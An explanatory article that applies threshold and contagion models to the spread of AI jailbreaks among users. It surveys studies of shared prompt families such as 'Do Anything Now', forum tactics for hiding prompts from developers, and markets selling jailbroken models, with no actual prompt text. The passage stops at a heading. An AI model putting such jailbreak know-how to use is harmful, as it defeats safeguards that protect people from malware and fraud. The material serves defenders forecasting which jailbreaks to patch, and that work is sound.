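# Threshold models and the spread of AI jailbreaks: can a tipping point be forecast?

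## What a jailbreak, a threshold and a tipping point are

A jailbreak is a way of getting an AI model to answer requests that its developer has trained it to refuse. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT will normally refuse to write malware or plan a fraud. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, some users have looked for wordings that get around these refusals and posted them for others to copy. Most of these wordings soon fall out of use. A few reach thousands of people and stay in use until the developer patches them. A patch is any change to the model, or to a filter around it, that stops a jailbreak from working.

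Sociologists have long asked why some behaviours spread and others don't. Threshold models, which Thomas Schelling and Mark Granovetter developed in the 1970s to explain segregated neighbourhoods and riots, assume that people act once enough others have acted. In such a model, a small difference at the start can determine whether a behaviour stops after a few people or becomes a mass movement. For jailbreaks, the practical question is whether anyone can predict which ones will spread widely, and when. A developer who could do so would know which to patch first. Developers still need this help because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, the success rate of attacks on safeguards is falling but still relatively high.

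### One technique, many prompts

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines a jailbreak as an attack that a model's own user makes through the prompt to get around restrictions on the model's output. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) counts any conversation that ends in harmful, toxic or inappropriate output, whatever the user intended. In practice, it counts a jailbreak as successful if both the user's and the model's messages have toxicity scores above 0.5, a test that 36,288 of 2.2 million logged conversations met. This rule suits a study of harm but is poorly suited to a study of spread, because a crude question that gets a crude reply counts as a success even if the user has never heard of a jailbreak.

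A jailbreak technique is a reusable way of getting a model to answer requests it is trained to refuse, and one person can pass it to another. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) call the reusable part of a malicious prompt the exploit and the particular harmful request the payload. Much of what people post as jailbreaks has no reusable part. Of 2,674 posted prompts from an existing jailbreak collection, they could confirm only about 900 as general-purpose. The rest included one-off role-plays, harmful requests with no jailbreak attached, and harmless prompts.

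Some people copy an exploit word for word and others reword it, so a single technique produces many near-identical texts. A prompt family is a cluster of such texts. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this cluster a "jailbreak community", though its members are texts. A user community is a group of people who share prompts in one place, such as a subreddit, a Discord server or a prompt-listing site. One technique can span several families, because two families can use the same idea and a heavily reworded copy falls outside its original family. A count by family can therefore show a technique declining when its users have only reworded the prompt.

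### Seeing, trying, using and sharing

A member of a prompt-sharing forum may see a jailbreak, try it, keep using it, and post it for others. Many datasets don't distinguish between these events, although a member can do some without the others. For example, a member may see a prompt and ignore it, try it once and stop, use it daily without ever posting it, or post it without testing it.

Adoption here means a user's first use of a technique. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more loosely, as starting to use a technology in one's operations or daily practices, which is closer to habit. First use is narrower and has a date, which any model of timing requires.

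Public data mostly record the sharing of jailbreaks rather than their use. Forum archives and listing sites keep each post, its date and the account that posted it, and some listing sites also kept votes. Shen and colleagues, for example, could count 803 accounts that had shared jailbreak prompts, but not the people who used them. Developers' logs record use, but Piet and colleagues rule out testing on that traffic because of privacy restrictions.

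*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is a partial exception. The researchers offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their conversations logged, and gathered about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. They counted occurrences and users separately for seven well-known jailbreak prompts. A prompt known as "Narotica" had the most occurrences, 3,903, but these came from only 211 users, or more than 18 uses each. "Do Anything Now" had the most users, 531, which was two and a half times as many as Narotica, but it appeared only 2,337 times, or a little over four uses each.

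Even this log is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues estimated users from internet addresses, which can change, and a person's first appearance in their service may not be that person's first use anywhere. They noticed that many prompts were exact copies of ones circulating online, which suggests that use follows sharing, but the log doesn't record where a user saw the prompt or how many times.

The difference between using a jailbreak and sharing it matters for threshold models. If one forum member posts a technique and ten thousand people copy it without posting, there is only one post to count. Ten hobbyists who tinker with variants leave ten posts and perhaps very little use. Sharing may therefore be a poor record of the adoption that a forecaster wants to predict. It may still be quite a good record of the social signal that people respond to, because forum members can't see each other's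 private chats either and react to posts, comments and votes.

### Thresholds and contagion

A threshold is the number or share of other people who must adopt a behavior before a given person does. A forum member who ignores a new technique until five others have reported using it has a threshold of five. The threshold distribution describes how thresholds vary across a population. A forum might have a few members who try every new technique immediately and a larger number who wait until many others have done so.

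A cascade is a chain of adoptions in which each makes further ones more likely. Suppose one member reports success with a new technique. Two members who were waiting for a first report then try it and say so. The three reports bring in four more members who were waiting for three. Seven people have now adopted the technique, though only the first would have done so without earlier reports.

In simple contagion, a single exposure can be enough, as when a member reads one post, copies the prompt and uses it that evening. In complex contagion, people need several exposures from different sources, as when a member scrolls past the first post and tries the technique only after two unconnected people have vouched for it. Some researchers use "complex contagion" more broadly. *Analysing the Social Spread of Behaviour* (2020) applies it to any spread in which the chance of adopting depends on more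 than the number of ties to people who already know the behaviour. Under complex contagion, the best-connected people may adopt late, so watching them would give a forecaster no early warning.

Granovetter's rule was one of the first mathematical models of complex contagion. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) points out that it accommodates imitation and social pressure more easily than other reasons for adopting an innovation. This limit matters for jailbreaks because users can see whether one works by trying it, and may keep using it simply because it works, regardless of how many others do.

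When people differ in their thresholds and contacts, the algebra gets hard, so researchers use agent-based simulation, in which they give each simulated person a rule and track what the population does. A researcher might give 10,000 simulated forum members the rule "try the jailbreak after three people I follow have tried it", start with a few members who have already tried it, and count adopters each day. *Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation* (2025) describes the method as attractive because local interactions produce the global pattern and researchers can run hypothetical cases without real-world consequences.

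A model can produce a cascade in simulation without being able to predict a real one. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026), for example, models firms that adopt a digital technology by copying successful neighbours. A small, well-placed minority of receptive firms can set off adoption across the whole system, but only for some settings of the model's parameters. The paper describes the model as explanatory and disclaims any forecast for a particular industry.

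### A sudden rise without a tipping point

A tipping point is a level of adoption below which spread dies back and above which it sustains itself. A take-off is the moment growth visibly speeds up. A simple calculation shows why the two should be kept separate, though people often treat them as the same thing.

Take a forum of 10,000 members, ten of whom use a new technique. Each day every user shows it to one member picked at random, and anyone who sees it adopts it. There are no thresholds here beyond a single exposure. If *x* is the number of users and *N* the size of the forum, then (ignoring the chance that two users pick the same person)

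*x* tomorrow = *x* + *x*(1 − *x*/*N*)

At first almost everyone picked is new to the technique, so the number of users nearly doubles each day. Later most of those picked already have it, and growth stalls. After five days there are about 315 users, too few for most observers to notice. After ten days there are about 6,400, and after thirteen almost the whole forum uses it. The curve is S-shaped, with a steep rise in the second week. Yet no level of adoption separates success from failure. Starting with one user instead of ten would only delay the same curve by a little over three days.

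Suppose instead that each member uses the technique tomorrow only if at least 1,000 people used it today. The forum then has a tipping point at 1,000 users, because 999 users today would lead to none tomorrow, while 1,000 would lead to 10,000. Real members' thresholds would differ, which would make the jump less abrupt but could still leave a tipping point.

Both forums can produce a sudden rise, so the rise alone is no evidence of a tipping point. The forums differ in what would have happened from a smaller start, which a researcher can't learn from a single successful jailbreak. The researcher would need to compare many techniques that started with different numbers of users, including techniques that failed, or find a case in which something removed a large share of the users and see whether their number recovered.

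People sometimes also use "tipping point" for a change familiar from epidemics, when the average number of new people to whom each user passes a technique before giving it up rises above one. If the average is below one, the technique dwindles however many people start with it. If it is above one, the technique can grow from almost nothing, though a very small start may still die out by bad luck. This kind of tipping point depends on the rate at which users pass the technique on, not on a critical number of adopters, and a patch could bring the average below one overnight.

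S-shaped curves arise easily without any threshold rule. In *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents* (2026), simulated users run by language models pass a news item through a network. Each neighbour decides at random whether to share it, and total engagement still follows such a curve.

In one real-world case, the messaging app Jodel had a small, slowly growing following in Saudi Arabia until new users suddenly arrived from all over the country. Jodel connects only people who are near one another, so existing users could hardly have recruited people nationwide all at once. *Characterizing the country-wide adoption and evolution of the Jodel messaging app* (2022) traces the jump to social media influencers on other platforms and identifies 15 of them. The company itself had not advertised there. The evidence is mostly the timing and the app's design, which falls short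 of proof, but a threshold model fitted to Jodel's own users would probably have been wrong about this take-off.

### Three possible answers, and a gap

Three views differ on what determines which jailbreak technique takes off and when. On the threshold view, a technique spreads when enough people have adopted it to persuade the next most cautious group, so a forecaster should measure users' thresholds. On the popularity view, one exposure is enough, and spread depends on which prompts are at the top of a listing or feed, so a forecaster should watch rankings and votes. On the outside-events view, both of these matter less than events such as a patch, a new model or a ban on a forum, so a forecaster should watch the developers and platforms.

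These views can all be partly true. For example, a ban might send users to a site where a ranking then helps jailbreaks spread. The views all come from diffusion research, the study of how behaviours, products and ideas spread. Few of the people who developed them have written about jailbreaks, so their predictions for jailbreaks are mostly extrapolations.

No published study appears to fit a threshold model to the spread of jailbreaks among people; searches of preprints and the wider web up to December 2026 found none. Creo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that how jailbreaks originate and evolve in practice "remains largely unexplored". Their work measures how complex jailbreak conversations are and does not examine who learned what from whom. *Agent Smith* (2024) simulates the spread of a jailbreak, but among AI agents.

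The closest thing to a model of human choice is a simulation that Piet and colleagues built to generate test data for a jailbreak detector. It uses archived votes from JailbreakChat, a site that listed jailbreak prompts in 2023. The model draws ten prompts for each day. On average, half the draws represent novices, who pick a prompt with probability proportional to its net votes, and half represent experienced users, who favour prompts whose votes are rising fastest. These rules are assumptions and were not fitted to observed behaviour. No user in the model has a threshold. Because the number of draws per day is fixed, the shares of rival prompts can change but the total amount of jailbreaking cannot grow.

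Thresholds can in principle be measured. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) repeated two earlier human choice experiments with AI agents, compared the adoption thresholds of the two groups, and then used the results to simulate diffusion. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with people who use jailbreaks, so any threshold in a model of their behaviour is for now an assumption.

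## How jailbreaks have spread since 2022

The fullest public record of jailbreaks spreading among people covers roughly the first year of ChatGPT. Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted online between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 (about 9%) were jailbreaks. Researchers and security companies have since monitored more platforms but have published few dates, so most of the evidence about timing still comes from 2023.

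The prompts came from 14 sources: three subreddits, six Discord servers, three prompt websites and two existing collections. Shen and colleagues chose large sources that were easy to find. For Discord, they searched a public directory for "ChatGPT", looked at the 20 servers with the most members and kept those with channels for collecting prompts. They identified most jailbreaks by the tags users had put on their own posts, then checked by hand. Their data would therefore miss jailbreaks that circulated only in private messages or on small servers, and probably those that their posters hadn't labelled.

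### Many one-time sharers and a few regulars

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 (78.7%) did so only once, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that most sharers were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and posted nine each on average. The owner of the busiest account, on Discord, refined and posted 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days, and moved quickly from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

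These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the regulars contributed. The study lists no accounts for JailbreakChat or the two existing collections, which supplied 81 of the jailbreaks, so the estimate covers the other 1,324. If each one-time sharer posted a single prompt, the other 171 accounts posted 692, or just over half. The 28 long-running accounts made up only 3.5% of sharers but posted about 250 prompts, or 19%, though most of the jailbreaks still came from other accounts.

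Activity on some criminal forums is more concentrated. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud boards on the darknet forum Dread, reports that 8.8% of users wrote 48.4% of the content. The comparison is loose because the 8.8% are the users who took part in at least three stages of the fraud trade, and the content includes comments as well as posts.

The people who shared jailbreaks were also a tiny part of the potential audience. The subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, and Shen and colleagues captured jailbreaks posted by 183 accounts there, equal to 1.4% of its membership. On the general subreddit r/ChatGPT, which had 2.3 million members, they captured jailbreaks from 147 accounts. Nobody knows how many of the other members tried a jailbreak. The comments under these posts often discussed whether the prompt worked. A cautious user might wait for such reports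 before trying a prompt, but the study didn't measure whether the comments changed anyone's behaviour.

### Most prompt families stayed small

To sort the jailbreaks into families, Shen and colleagues compared every pair of prompts by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They linked two prompts if their similarity score was above 0.5. A clustering algorithm then found 131 groups with many links inside them and few to the outside.

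About 91% of these families contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, a small family came from two accounts, appeared in two sources and lasted 42 days from its first post to its last. The dozen or so larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days.

The most widely spread family, which Shen and colleagues call "Basic", contains the original "Do Anything Now" prompt and its close variants. Thirty-nine accounts posted these prompts between 8 January and 11 October 2023, and they suggest that OpenAI's patches may have ended the family's spread. Forty accounts posted prompts from "Advanced", a family of longer and more elaborate prompts, over 280 days. But one of the 11 largest families had only seven accounts and lasted 68 days.

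Part of the difference in lifetime between small and large families is arithmetic. Suppose people posted members of a family at random moments during a period of *T* days. With *n* posts, the average gap between the first and the last would be

*T*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

Over a year, that gives about 122 days for two posts and 336 days for 24. The larger family would appear to last almost three times as long even though it was no more durable. The gap in the real data is about fivefold, so a good part of it may come from counting more posts. Anyone fitting a model to these lifetimes would need to allow for the number of posts.

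The lifetime estimates have other weaknesses. Two of the largest families were still getting new posts in the week before the collection closed in December 2023, so their true lifetimes may be longer. A stricter cut-off than 0.5 would break some long-lived families into several short-lived ones. People can also keep using a saved prompt after its family's last post, for as long as the prompt works.

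To explain why a few families did so much better than the rest, Shen and colleagues suggest that once a prompt proves effective, users carry it to other platforms and write variants. Five of the prompts they tested got answers to forbidden questions more than 95% of the time from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. But popularity could also make a family more effective, because more people tinker with it and some of their variants will work better than the original. The researchers tested the prompts after they had spread, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

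### From forums to websites

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt websites later. Shen and colleagues found an average lag of 23 days, which excludes jailbreak families that never reached a website.

Even the "Basic" family took about a month to spread to other communities. Its first recorded prompt appeared on the subreddit r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023, and variants began to appear on other subreddits and on Discord on 9 February.

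A family called "Anarchy" spread much more slowly. It started on Discord and took 109 days to reach a website and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found Discord members explicitly asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, where developers might notice them. The delay may therefore have had little to do with how many people were willing to use the prompts. The family's last recorded post came only 17 days after it reached Reddit, so a forecaster who saw only Reddit would have discovered it late and might have thought it was new.

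At most 35 of the 803 distinct accounts, or about 4%, shared jailbreaks in more than one source under an identity that the researchers could match, since the counts of sharing accounts in each source add up to only 838. Yet even small jailbreak families appeared in two sources on average. It seems that when a jailbreak moved between sources, somebody other than its first poster usually moved it, although one person with different names on Reddit and Discord would be counted as two.

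During 2023, websites replaced Reddit and Discord as the main source of jailbreaks. Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreaks until August, but websites supplied more than 75% from September onwards. FlowGPT, a site where users post and discover prompts, was the largest single source, with 405 of the 1,405 jailbreaks. Two of the 11 largest families appeared only there. Shen and colleagues attribute the change to users who packaged a prompt with a model and released the combination on a website, while the forums became places to promote it.

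The way the data was collected may explain some of this shift. Collection from Reddit stopped at the end of November, for example, which raises the websites' share for December. But this cutoff can't explain the change in September, and the families found only on FlowGPT suggest a real shift.

### Exposure, use and copying

Fitting a threshold model requires data on how many adopters each person had seen before adopting, and on people who saw the same number but didn't adopt. Without the second group, a researcher can't tell a low threshold from a high one. The 2023 data cover only posts, so they include neither.

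They also don't record who copied whom. If one account posts a prompt in March and another posts a near-copy in April, the second may have copied the first, or both may have copied a video or tweet outside the 14 sources. The dates can rule out some routes but can't establish any, so the paths between platforms show only the order in which a prompt was first seen on each.

Other datasets fill only some of these gaps. Creo and colleagues tried to follow jailbreaks over time through several collections of conversations and prompts, but some collections were concentrated in short periods and two had no dates. Cisco's security group Talos has gathered a more direct record of use. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes the group's logs, taken from attackers' own machines, of the prompts they typed into AI tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. However, these people were already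 known as attackers and may be quite unlike the hobbyists who posted most of the jailbreaks in 2023.

### Monitoring since 2025

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to watch many platforms continuously and follow jailbreaks as they move, which earlier work had not done. Its software agents check Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and security forums every hour. They filter posts by keyword, then use a language model to judge which are relevant.

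From January to May 2025, the system gathered 352 candidates, and the researchers could read 312 of them. After they merged near-duplicates, 198 distinct prompts remained. Of these, 42.9% came from Discord, 31.3% from Reddit, 18.2% from GitHub and 7.6% from security forums. None came from X, although the system monitored it.

The study is much less informative about spread than its design suggests. It describes a single snapshot, and Gasmi and colleagues leave tracking over time to future work. Their diagram of a jailbreak moving from forums through GitHub and Discord to Reddit is a hypothetical example. Merging the near-duplicates made sense for testing the prompts on AI models, but it removed 114 records that could have helped in studying spread, since each might be a copy with its own place and date.

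The discussion section describes Discord's share as covering "first-seen" jailbreaks, but a snapshot shows only where the system found a prompt, which may not be where it began. The paper also describes narrowing about 2.1 million posts a day to 2,800 unique vulnerabilities, which is hard to reconcile with 198 in five months. The platform shares are best read as describing one small English-language sample.

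Gasmi and colleagues tried 71 ways of altering prompts on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and only 16.9% had meaningful success in more than one model family. This limited transfer would have mattered less in 2023, because about 90% of the jailbreaks on FlowGPT were aimed at GPT-3.5, so nearly everyone interested in jailbreaks could have used the same prompts. If techniques now work mainly on one company's models, each technique has fewer possible adopters, and it makes less sense to use a single threshold distribution for all jailbreak users.

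By 2026, jailbreakers seemed to use different platforms for different purposes. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes research by Open Measures, a company that monitors online threats, according to which people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, sell them on Telegram and promote them on X. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the Open Measures report, told IT Brew that jailbreaking had grown from a niche interest into a "cross-platform ecosystem" with a division of labour. He called his view that X is a gateway to other platforms "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

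In 2023, by contrast, Reddit was a common starting point. It is unclear whether behaviour changed or researchers looked elsewhere, since Shen and colleagues collected nothing from 4chan or Telegram. Open Measures also has a commercial interest in fringe platforms, because it offers a product for watching them. Its *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* (2026) argues that threats often develop for months in fringe communities before they reach the major platforms. The "Anarchy" family fits that argument, but the "Basic" family doesn't.

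Old prompts can remain in circulation for years. The security company Bitsight monitored forums, GitHub and Telegram from July 2025 to July 2026. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens shows a forum advertisement for a free ChatGPT jailbreak that had been active since 2023. An old post is weak evidence of use, because leaving one up takes no effort. Stevens also reports that users were moving from fixed prompts to repeatable workflows that try several models and retry after a refusal. Grouping jailbreaks by the similarity of their text, as Shen and colleagues did, would probably miss much of this activity.

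### Jailbreaks for sale

Some jailbreaks that began as free text have become products, sometimes quickly. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes one Russian-speaking seller. In March 2026, the seller posted a guide on a cybercrime forum that explained how to get Anthropic's Claude Opus to write malware. By June, the seller was marketing a complete AI-powered hacking platform.

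Other sellers offer access to models they have already jailbroken. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two such tools on the criminal site BreachForums, one running on xAI's Grok and the other on Mistral's Mixtral. Sellers have marketed jailbroken tools for as much as $5,000, according to SC Media UK's *Jailbroken AI Tools sold on BreachForums*. Sellers now also advertise openly. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, reports on a subscription chatbot for criminals that appears in Google's search results and has a public page with five price tiers. Researchers at the security company ThreatDown found that the service was reselling jailbroken access to Grok.

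Buyers of underground AI services may not know they are using a jailbreak. Google describes one service that claimed to run its own models but relied on jailbroken commercial ones.

Jailbreak services change what a forecaster would have to count. When people share a prompt on a forum, each new user has to find, copy and try it, and some post variants that leave a public record. With a service, the seller applies the technique for the customer, can replace it after a patch without telling anyone, and may use the same prompt for one customer or thousands. A forecaster would therefore have to count adoption of the service separately from adoption of the technique, and neither necessarily leaves any public text.

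It is unclear how many people buy malicious AI services. Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that purchases of purpose-built services peaked and then declined as criminals came to doubt their quality. Most attackers instead abused ordinary commercial models, through either legitimate accounts or stolen credentials. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) documents sellers of access keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, and forums that have opened channels on jailbreaking.

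Counts of posts about illicit uses of AI have risen sharply, but this doesn't contradict Check Point's account of falling demand, because sellers can advertise more without gaining customers. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* (2026) found 17.4 million such posts in October 2026, nearly double the 8.8 million in September. Telegram alone had 13.6 million posts advertising AI services, while Signal, the next largest platform, had 27,448. Flashpoint warns that sellers repeat the same advertisement across many channels, so the number of posts isn't the number of offers or sellers, and that its search terms change over time. The figures also cover far more than jailbreaks, including deepfakes for getting past identity checks.

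Some buyers may be giving up on jailbreaks. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT* (Markovic, 2026) describes a subscription service that its seller offers as a replacement for jailbreaking mainstream chatbots. If such services work well, a jailbreak could lose users to them even while it still works.

Free sharing continues alongside the trade. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. The next day, according to ZeroFox's *Flash Report* (2026), someone on a dark web forum claimed to have got around its restrictions on security topics, and posted a demonstration and the complete jailbreak file. On another forum, a user asked whether anyone had tested the jailbreak on the new models, and mentioned that Telegram channels and bots were selling cheap jailbreak prompts. ZeroFox found offers on Telegram for older Claude models but none for Fable 5.

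That question is about the closest the public record comes to showing somebody with a threshold. It is only one post, and the user may just have wanted to avoid wasting time. The claimed jailbreak may also have been more limited than it seemed. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research group FAR.AI reports that it tested four models and found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although a narrower one could still exist. Its researchers broke Grok 4.5 for $58. Some of their successful jailbreaks used building blocks from public forums and code repositories, so freely shared material was still useful to an attacker in 2026.

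### Patterns to explain

Any explanation of why some jailbreaks take off has to fit these patterns, most of them from 2023:

- Most prompt families die after a handful of posts from one or two people.
- A few last for months, and at least one jailbreak from 2023 was still on offer in 2026.
- Most sharers post once, while a few accounts keep refining and posting jailbreaks for months.
- Movement between platforms often takes weeks, and members of a user community sometimes hold a jailbreak back on purpose.

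## The threshold view: adoption depends on how many others have adopted

Most prompt families fall out of use early. On the threshold view, this can happen even to a jailbreak technique that works well, because the people who would have adopted it next were waiting for one or two more people to use it first. A more obvious explanation is that the prompts didn't work well enough.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) made the general case, with riots as its main example. It considered choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where the benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people choose each option. The chance of arrest falls as a riot grows, so a reckless person will join a small riot and a cautious person only a large one. A person's threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining, as that person sees them, begin to exceed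 the drawbacks. Granovetter thought the same reasoning could apply to strikes, rumours, birth control in Korean villages and walking out of a boring lecture.

Schelling had already used thresholds in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) to study how neighbourhoods divide by race. In 1978 he published a more general model of "critical mass", and *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists seminar attendance, jaywalking and applause among its applications. Schelling and Granovetter both warned against inferring what people want from what the group does. If they were right, a jailbreak that reached thousands of users may have been no more attractive than one that reached three.

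### Why a jailbreak user might wait

Users may wait to adopt a jailbreak because they doubt that it works. Many posted prompts aren't reusable jailbreaks, so trying them at random would waste a lot of time. Other people's reports help users find the ones that work. Granovetter and Soong (1986), in *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand*, describe the same behavior among shoppers. Buyers can judge some goods only by using them, so they take the number of previous buyers as a sign of quality, as diners do when they check how full a restaurant is.

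Effort is another reason the number of adopters matters. A user has to find a working copy of the prompt and perhaps adapt it to a newer model. Both get easier as more people use the technique and post advice. Granovetter and Soong make a similar point about products whose accessories and repairs get cheaper as the products become popular.

Users may also fear losing their accounts. A larger crowd protects them less than it protected Granovetter's rioters, because a developer that scans conversations automatically can suspend a thousand accounts almost as easily as ten. Other users mainly provide evidence about the risk, which looks small if fifty people say they have used a technique and none mentions a ban.

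Trying a jailbreak usually takes a minute or two, so people may not wait for others to try it first. Granovetter wrote that his model would be of little interest if nearly everyone had a threshold of 0% or 100%. Jailbreaks might come close to that, because people who badly want a refused answer may try anything, and most other people may never try at all. He also discussed Max Weber's example of a crowd opening umbrellas in a shower, where most people respond to the rain and hardly at all to each other. Similarly, a patch that breaks a popular jailbreak could send many users looking for a replacement on the same day.

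People can respond only to adoption they can see. Granovetter considered women who adopt family planning but keep it private. Enough women may have adopted to meet the next group's thresholds, but the next group doesn't know it and so doesn't act. The same could happen on a forum, because most jailbreak use is private.

### One member's threshold can decide the outcome

Granovetter's best-known example involves a crowd of 100 people in a square, but it works equally well for a forum of 100 members in which somebody has just posted a new jailbreak. One member has a threshold of 0 and will try the technique even if nobody else has. Another has a threshold of 1, another a threshold of 2, and so on, up to a member who will wait for 99 others. The first member tries the technique and reports that it works. That is enough for the member with a threshold of 1, whose report brings the total to two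 and so persuades the member with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 adopt it.

Suppose the member with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead. The first member tries the technique and reports success, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others to adopt it. The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51, while the number of adopters has fallen from 100 to one. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing his first crowd as a mob of radicals and his second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds were almost identical. Someone comparing the two forums might make a similar mistake and conclude that the second had received a worse jailbreak.

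The first forum has no take-off. It gains one user in each round, which shows that a cascade can reach everyone without speeding up. The second forum has a tipping point at two users. If a visitor from another server posted a second report, both members with a threshold of 2 would join, and the cascade would continue until everyone had joined.

The position of the gap in the thresholds also matters. If the member with a threshold of 90 had waited for 91 others, the cascade would have stopped at 90 users instead of one. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for a cascade to reach all *N* members of a group. For every whole number *L* from 0 to *N* − 1, more than *L* members must have a threshold of *L* or less. The cascade stops at the first *L* for which this fails. In the altered forum it fails at *L* = 1, since only one member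 has a threshold of 1 or less.

Macy and Evtushenko add an extreme case, a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. Its members are on average much more willing to act than those of Granovetter's first crowd, but nobody ever starts because each is waiting for someone else to go first.

### From thresholds to a forecast

For larger forums, shares are easier to work with than individual members. Let *F*(*x*), the cumulative distribution of thresholds, be the share of members whose threshold is *x* or lower. If *F*(0.2) = 0.3, for example, 30% of members are willing to use the technique once 20% are using it.

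Let *r*(*t*) be the share of members who use the technique in round *t*. The users in the next round are the members whose thresholds are at or below *r*(*t*), and by definition their share is *F*(*r*(*t*)). This gives Granovetter's rule:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

Adoption stops changing at an equilibrium, where *r* = *F*(*r*). On a graph with *r* along the bottom and *F*(*r*) up the side, the equilibria are the points where the curve crosses the diagonal. The number of users rises in the next round wherever the curve is above the diagonal and falls wherever it is below.

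Adoption can settle at some crossings but not at others. Suppose the curve crosses the diagonal at *r\** and the current share of users differs from *r\** by a small amount *d*. In the next round the share will be roughly

*F*(*r\** + *d*) ≈ *r\** + *F*′(*r\**) × *d*

where *F*′ is the slope of the curve. Each round therefore multiplies the gap by the slope. If the slope is 0.5, the gap halves each time and adoption returns to *r\**. If the slope is 2, the gap doubles, so a forum slightly above *r\** keeps gaining users and a forum slightly below it keeps losing them. A crossing where the slope is greater than 1 is therefore a tipping point. A steep slope means that many members have thresholds close to *r\**, so a few extra users are enough to bring in a larger number of others.

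Below a tipping point, use of a technique declines only if people give it up when too few others use it. Granovetter's basic model doesn't include people giving it up, so adoption in a forum that falls short of the tipping point stalls instead of declining. That seems more realistic for jailbreaks, since a user has little reason to abandon one that still works. It also makes a tipping point harder to detect, because a technique that failed to spread would keep a few users and wouldn't visibly decline.

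### The same average with opposite outcomes

Granovetter then tried a more natural distribution, a bell curve of thresholds for 100 people with a mean of 25. He changed only the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary. As it increased towards about 12.2, the final number of adopters rose gradually to about six. Just past that value, the number of adopters jumped to nearly 100.

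The table shows how this happens by applying his rule on either side of the critical value. It gives the percentage of a large forum's members who use a technique in each round, starting from zero. The mean threshold is 25% in both cases.

| Round | Standard deviation 12 | Standard deviation 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 9 | 4 | 23 |
| 10 | 4 | 45 |
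| 11 | 4 | 94 |
| 12 | 4 | 100 |

With a standard deviation of 12, the curve crosses the diagonal at about 4%, 9% and 100%. Its slope is about 0.7 at the first crossing and 1.3 at the second, which makes 9% a tipping point. The forum settles at 4% and never reaches 9% by itself. If something from outside raised the share of users to 10%, adoption would continue to 100%.

As the standard deviation rises, the two lower crossings move towards each other. They meet when it reaches about 12.2 and disappear above that. At 13, the curve passes just above the diagonal, so adoption grows slowly where it would otherwise have stopped, and then speeds up.

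A wider range of thresholds can increase adoption because the forum has few members willing to go early, and a wider range adds more of them. With a standard deviation of 13, about 2.7% of members will adopt before anyone else has, compared with 1.9% when it is 12. But as the standard deviation grows much larger, the final number of adopters falls back towards 50, because nearly half of the members become too cautious ever to join. Granovetter admitted that he had no obvious sociological explanation for the jump at 12.2.

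The table suggests that a take-off would be hard to forecast. After three rounds, 3% and 6% of members in the two forums use the technique, and neither figure looks like the start of mass adoption. When adoption in the second forum jumps from 23% to 94%, no event at that moment causes it. An observer looking for a trigger would probably wrongly attribute the jump to something like a popular post or a new model released that week.

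Thresholds can also change while a technique spreads. Granovetter and Soong assume that a lower price reduces everyone's threshold for buying a product. Sales then rise gradually as the price falls, until the lower crossing disappears and sales jump. Reducing the effort needed to use a jailbreak could work like lowering a price. In 2023, users began packaging prompts with a model on websites, which made jailbreaks easier to use and may have lowered thresholds.

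The jump in adoption is hard to reverse. In Granovetter and Soong's model, a seller whose price cut sets off the jump can then raise the price most of the way back without losing the new buyers, because demand has moved to a different equilibrium. If jailbreaks behaved similarly, a patch that made a technique slightly harder to use might prevent a take-off, but would have little effect if it came a month later, after the technique had spread. A patch that stopped the technique completely would work at either time.

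### Chance and impulse

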